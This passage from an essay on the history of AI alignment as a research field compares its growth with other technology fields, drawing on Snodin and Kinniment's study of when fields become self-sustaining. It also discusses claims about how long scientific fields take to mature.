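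Alignment has had more money than most of these fields had when they were young. The $10 to $20 million that launched bioethics is perhaps $60 to $120 million in today's money, and Open Philanthropy's grants for work on advanced AI since 2024 alone exceed that. But donors to geriatrics could pay to spread treatments that worked, and donors to law and economics could spread a method that had already worked on markets. Alignment's donors can pay for training in interpretability or in evaluating current models, though nobody has an equally well-tried method for keeping a superintelligent system safe. Donors have to pay people to look for one, and a larger budget doesn't guarantee success.

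### How technology fields become self-sustaining

Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment tried to replace stories like these with a more systematic comparison. They studied ten academic fields whose main aim was to develop a technology, and asked when each became "self-sustaining", meaning that it could attract the money and people it needed without depending on a particular small group of people or funders. They judged this by looking for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and a clear identity, including agreement on the main problems.

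Snodin and Kinniment judged that eight of the ten fields had become self-sustaining. *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* gives their dates and reasons, which they called speculative.

| Field | Self-sustaining from | Main reason for choosing that year |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1955 | Several countries admitted that they had fusion programmes |
| Artificial intelligence | 1956 | The Dartmouth workshop brought researchers together and set their aims |
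| Solid-state batteries | 1992 | Researchers made the first fully solid lithium batteries |
| Quantum computing | 1996 | The US government announced its interest, after Shor's algorithm of 1994 |
| Genetic circuits | 2000 | Two papers in one issue of *Nature* described the first artificial gene circuits |
| DNA nanotechnology | 2001 | Several groups were active and the US was starting a large nanotechnology programme |
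| RNA vaccines | 2005 | Researchers found a way to avoid dangerous inflammation |
| Clean meat (grown from cells) | 2013 | The makers of a prototype burger presented it in public |

Eight fields took a median of 18 years to go from the first deliberate work on their technology to being self-sustaining. Genetic circuits took the least time, at 5 years, and clean meat the most, at 63. The other six took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 years.

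The two fields that had not become self-sustaining were atomically precise manufacturing, which is another name for Drexler's programme, and a plan to stop people ageing by repairing the damage in their bodies. One had been going for 31 years and the other for 40. Leaving them out would make the typical wait look too short, so Snodin and Kinniment used a standard method that counts them as still waiting. After 5 years, 90% of the ten fields were still waiting. The share fell to 70% after 16 years, 60% after 17, 50% after 19 and 30% after 26, then stayed there until clean meat succeeded at 63. The average wait is the length of each stretch multiplied by the share still waiting during it:

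5 × 1 + 11 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.5 + 37 × 0.3 ≈ 31 years.

The last stretch contributes 11 of those 31 years, so the average depends heavily on when clean meat began. Snodin and Kinniment date its start to the 1950s, when they think one man, Willem van Eelen, began working on it. Counting from the first influential paper, in 2005, would give 8 years instead of 63.

They also recorded, year by year, whether each of 29 conditions held for each field, such as the existence of a working prototype or a famous advocate. Before a field became self-sustaining, it usually had funders who tolerated failure, some practical work, an early prototype and a small network of researchers. It often had no famous advocate, and the public often hadn't heard of it. The two stalled fields had also received at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) for a decade or more, so funding alone wasn't enough.

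Snodin and Kinniment found two conditions that separated all the successes from both failures. The stalled fields had no early prototype, and they faced opposition from mainstream scientists. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, even in a search through 29 conditions. There are 45 ways to pick two fields out of ten, so a condition that holds for exactly eight of them has a 1 in 45 chance of missing the two stalled ones. Even if all 29 conditions held for exactly eight fields, chance would produce only about 0.6 such conditions on average. But the pattern doesn't show which way the influence runs, since scientists may oppose a field because nobody can build a prototype.

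### Alignment's own dates

If *Creating Friendly AI* marks the start, alignment began in 2001. The field was clearly not self-sustaining in 2010, when it depended on one small institute and a few donors, and probably not in 2016, when Open Philanthropy had only recently begun to fund it. By 2025 companies employed alignment researchers, and the British government had started its own grant programme, which drew applicants from hundreds of institutions. A reasonable estimate is therefore that the field became self-sustaining between 2023 and 2025, 22 to 24 years after it began. That is a little slower than the median but well within the range.

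This case is weakest on the requirement that researchers agree on the main problems. Wentworth and Ngo think most of their colleagues are working on the wrong problems. Someone who applies the requirement strictly could say that interpretability is self-sustaining but alignment as a whole is not.

Agent foundations would not pass, because it still has only a handful of paid researchers after 25 years. Of the ten technology fields, only clean meat became self-sustaining after more than 26 years.

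Alignment as a whole no longer faces much opposition at machine-learning conferences. Whether it has a prototype depends on the goal. Snodin and Kinniment set a low bar for prototypes. They counted an early fusion device that produced some fusion reactions but far too few to generate useful power. By that standard, a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests is a prototype of an aligned AI. Yudkowsky would answer that it isn't one, because the training method works only while people can still check the AI's answers.

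Fusion also shows that a field can be self-sustaining long before it achieves its practical goal. By this count it became self-sustaining in 1955, but seventy years later no power station was selling electricity from fusion. A reader of the study also objected that a field would still count as self-sustaining if an industry funded it generously to influence its conclusions. The same concern applies to funding from AI companies.

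### Whether demanding fields need 30 to 40 years

The psychologist who replied to Soares in 2023 gave a figure of 30 to 40 years, but for a stage that is harder to reach, Kuhn's normal science. He reasoned that a field's founders win over talented young people, who spend years adding details to the founders' theories. A younger generation then takes 20 to 30 years to develop serious criticism or find common ground between rival founders. He knew of no case in which anyone had sped this up.

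He estimated that alignment was 10 to 15 years old. By his own rule that a field takes 30 to 40 years to mature, it would need another 15 to 30 years, though he wrote at least 25 to 35. If the count starts in 2001 instead, alignment would mature between 2031 and 2041.

He gave no list of fields to support the rule, and exceptions are easy to find. Biologists rediscovered Mendel's work in 1900, and by 1915 Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students had a theory of genes on chromosomes that others could build on. The phage group took 13 years to get from its founders' first meeting to the structure of DNA. On the other hand, Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most geologists didn't accept the idea until the 1960s.

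How long complexity theory, which Shimi gave as an example of a field with a paradigm, took to mature depends heavily on the starting date. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns set out its basic definitions in 1965. Within seven years, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp had shown that a fast method for any one of a large family of important problems would give a fast method for all of them. But if the count starts with Alan Turing's 1936 paper on the mathematics of computation, Cook's 1971 result came 35 years later, exactly as the rule predicts. Because the rule fits or fails depending on the starting date chosen, it is little use for predicting when alignment will mature.

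The explanation behind the rule is more useful than the number. It fits Soares's description of researchers who each pursue their founder's vision, and it implies that progress in alignment will have to wait for people with no ties to Yudkowsky or Christiano. Many such people already work in the field, since most safety papers now have no visible tie to the older organisations. But genetics and complexity theory moved ahead without waiting for a generation to retire, once somebody produced a result that people with other ideas wanted to use. The explanation also depends on people doing the research. If AI systems do much of it, the pace will depend less on human careers, though people will still have to decide which results to believe.

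### Why these comparisons are weak guides

The two studies together contain only three stalled fields: cryonics, Drexler's nanotechnology (which appears in both) and the plan to stop ageing. All three were popular with the same futurists who took an early interest in Friendly AI, so they share many features, including huge ambition, a small circle of supporters and claims that nobody could test soon. Any of these might explain why the fields stalled. Although they seem ideal comparisons for Friendly AI, the three cases are too similar to show whether early publicity did any harm.

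Snodin and Kinniment acknowledged that they had probably picked the stalled fields because people in their own circles talked about them. Fields that fail quietly leave few histories and are hard to find. The same researcher judged both when a field became self-sustaining and which conditions held in each year, usually after 10 to 20 hours of reading. That could easily make the conditions seem to be met together just as the field succeeded, and Snodin found a suspicious spike in the data at exactly that point.

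Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 major fields and concluded that new methods and tools led to them. Alignment fits this pattern quite well, since it grew fastest once researchers had language models to experiment on. But a sample of major fields leaves out the new tools that didn't produce one, so it can't show how often a powerful method produces a field.

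Events outside a field often mattered more than anything its members planned. In 1951 a false report of controlled fusion made several governments think they were behind in a race. Peter Shor's algorithm gave governments a reason to care about quantum computers, because it threatened their codes. Bioethics and MIRI's field also gained from inventions made by others, the heart transplant and ChatGPT. Without a similar outside event, someone who copied everything MIRI did between 2001 and 2022 in another subject would probably have a small institute and many blog posts.

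Historians could make a fairer test by choosing the fields before they know which ones succeeded. They might take every scientific journal founded in 1975 with a new subject in its title and find out which subjects still had researchers, jobs and usable results fifty years later. They could then ask whether the fields that disappeared had sought press attention, insulted neighbouring fields or lacked a prototype more often than those that lasted. This list would still miss groups that never started a journal, such as Friendly AI's founders, who had not started one after twenty years.
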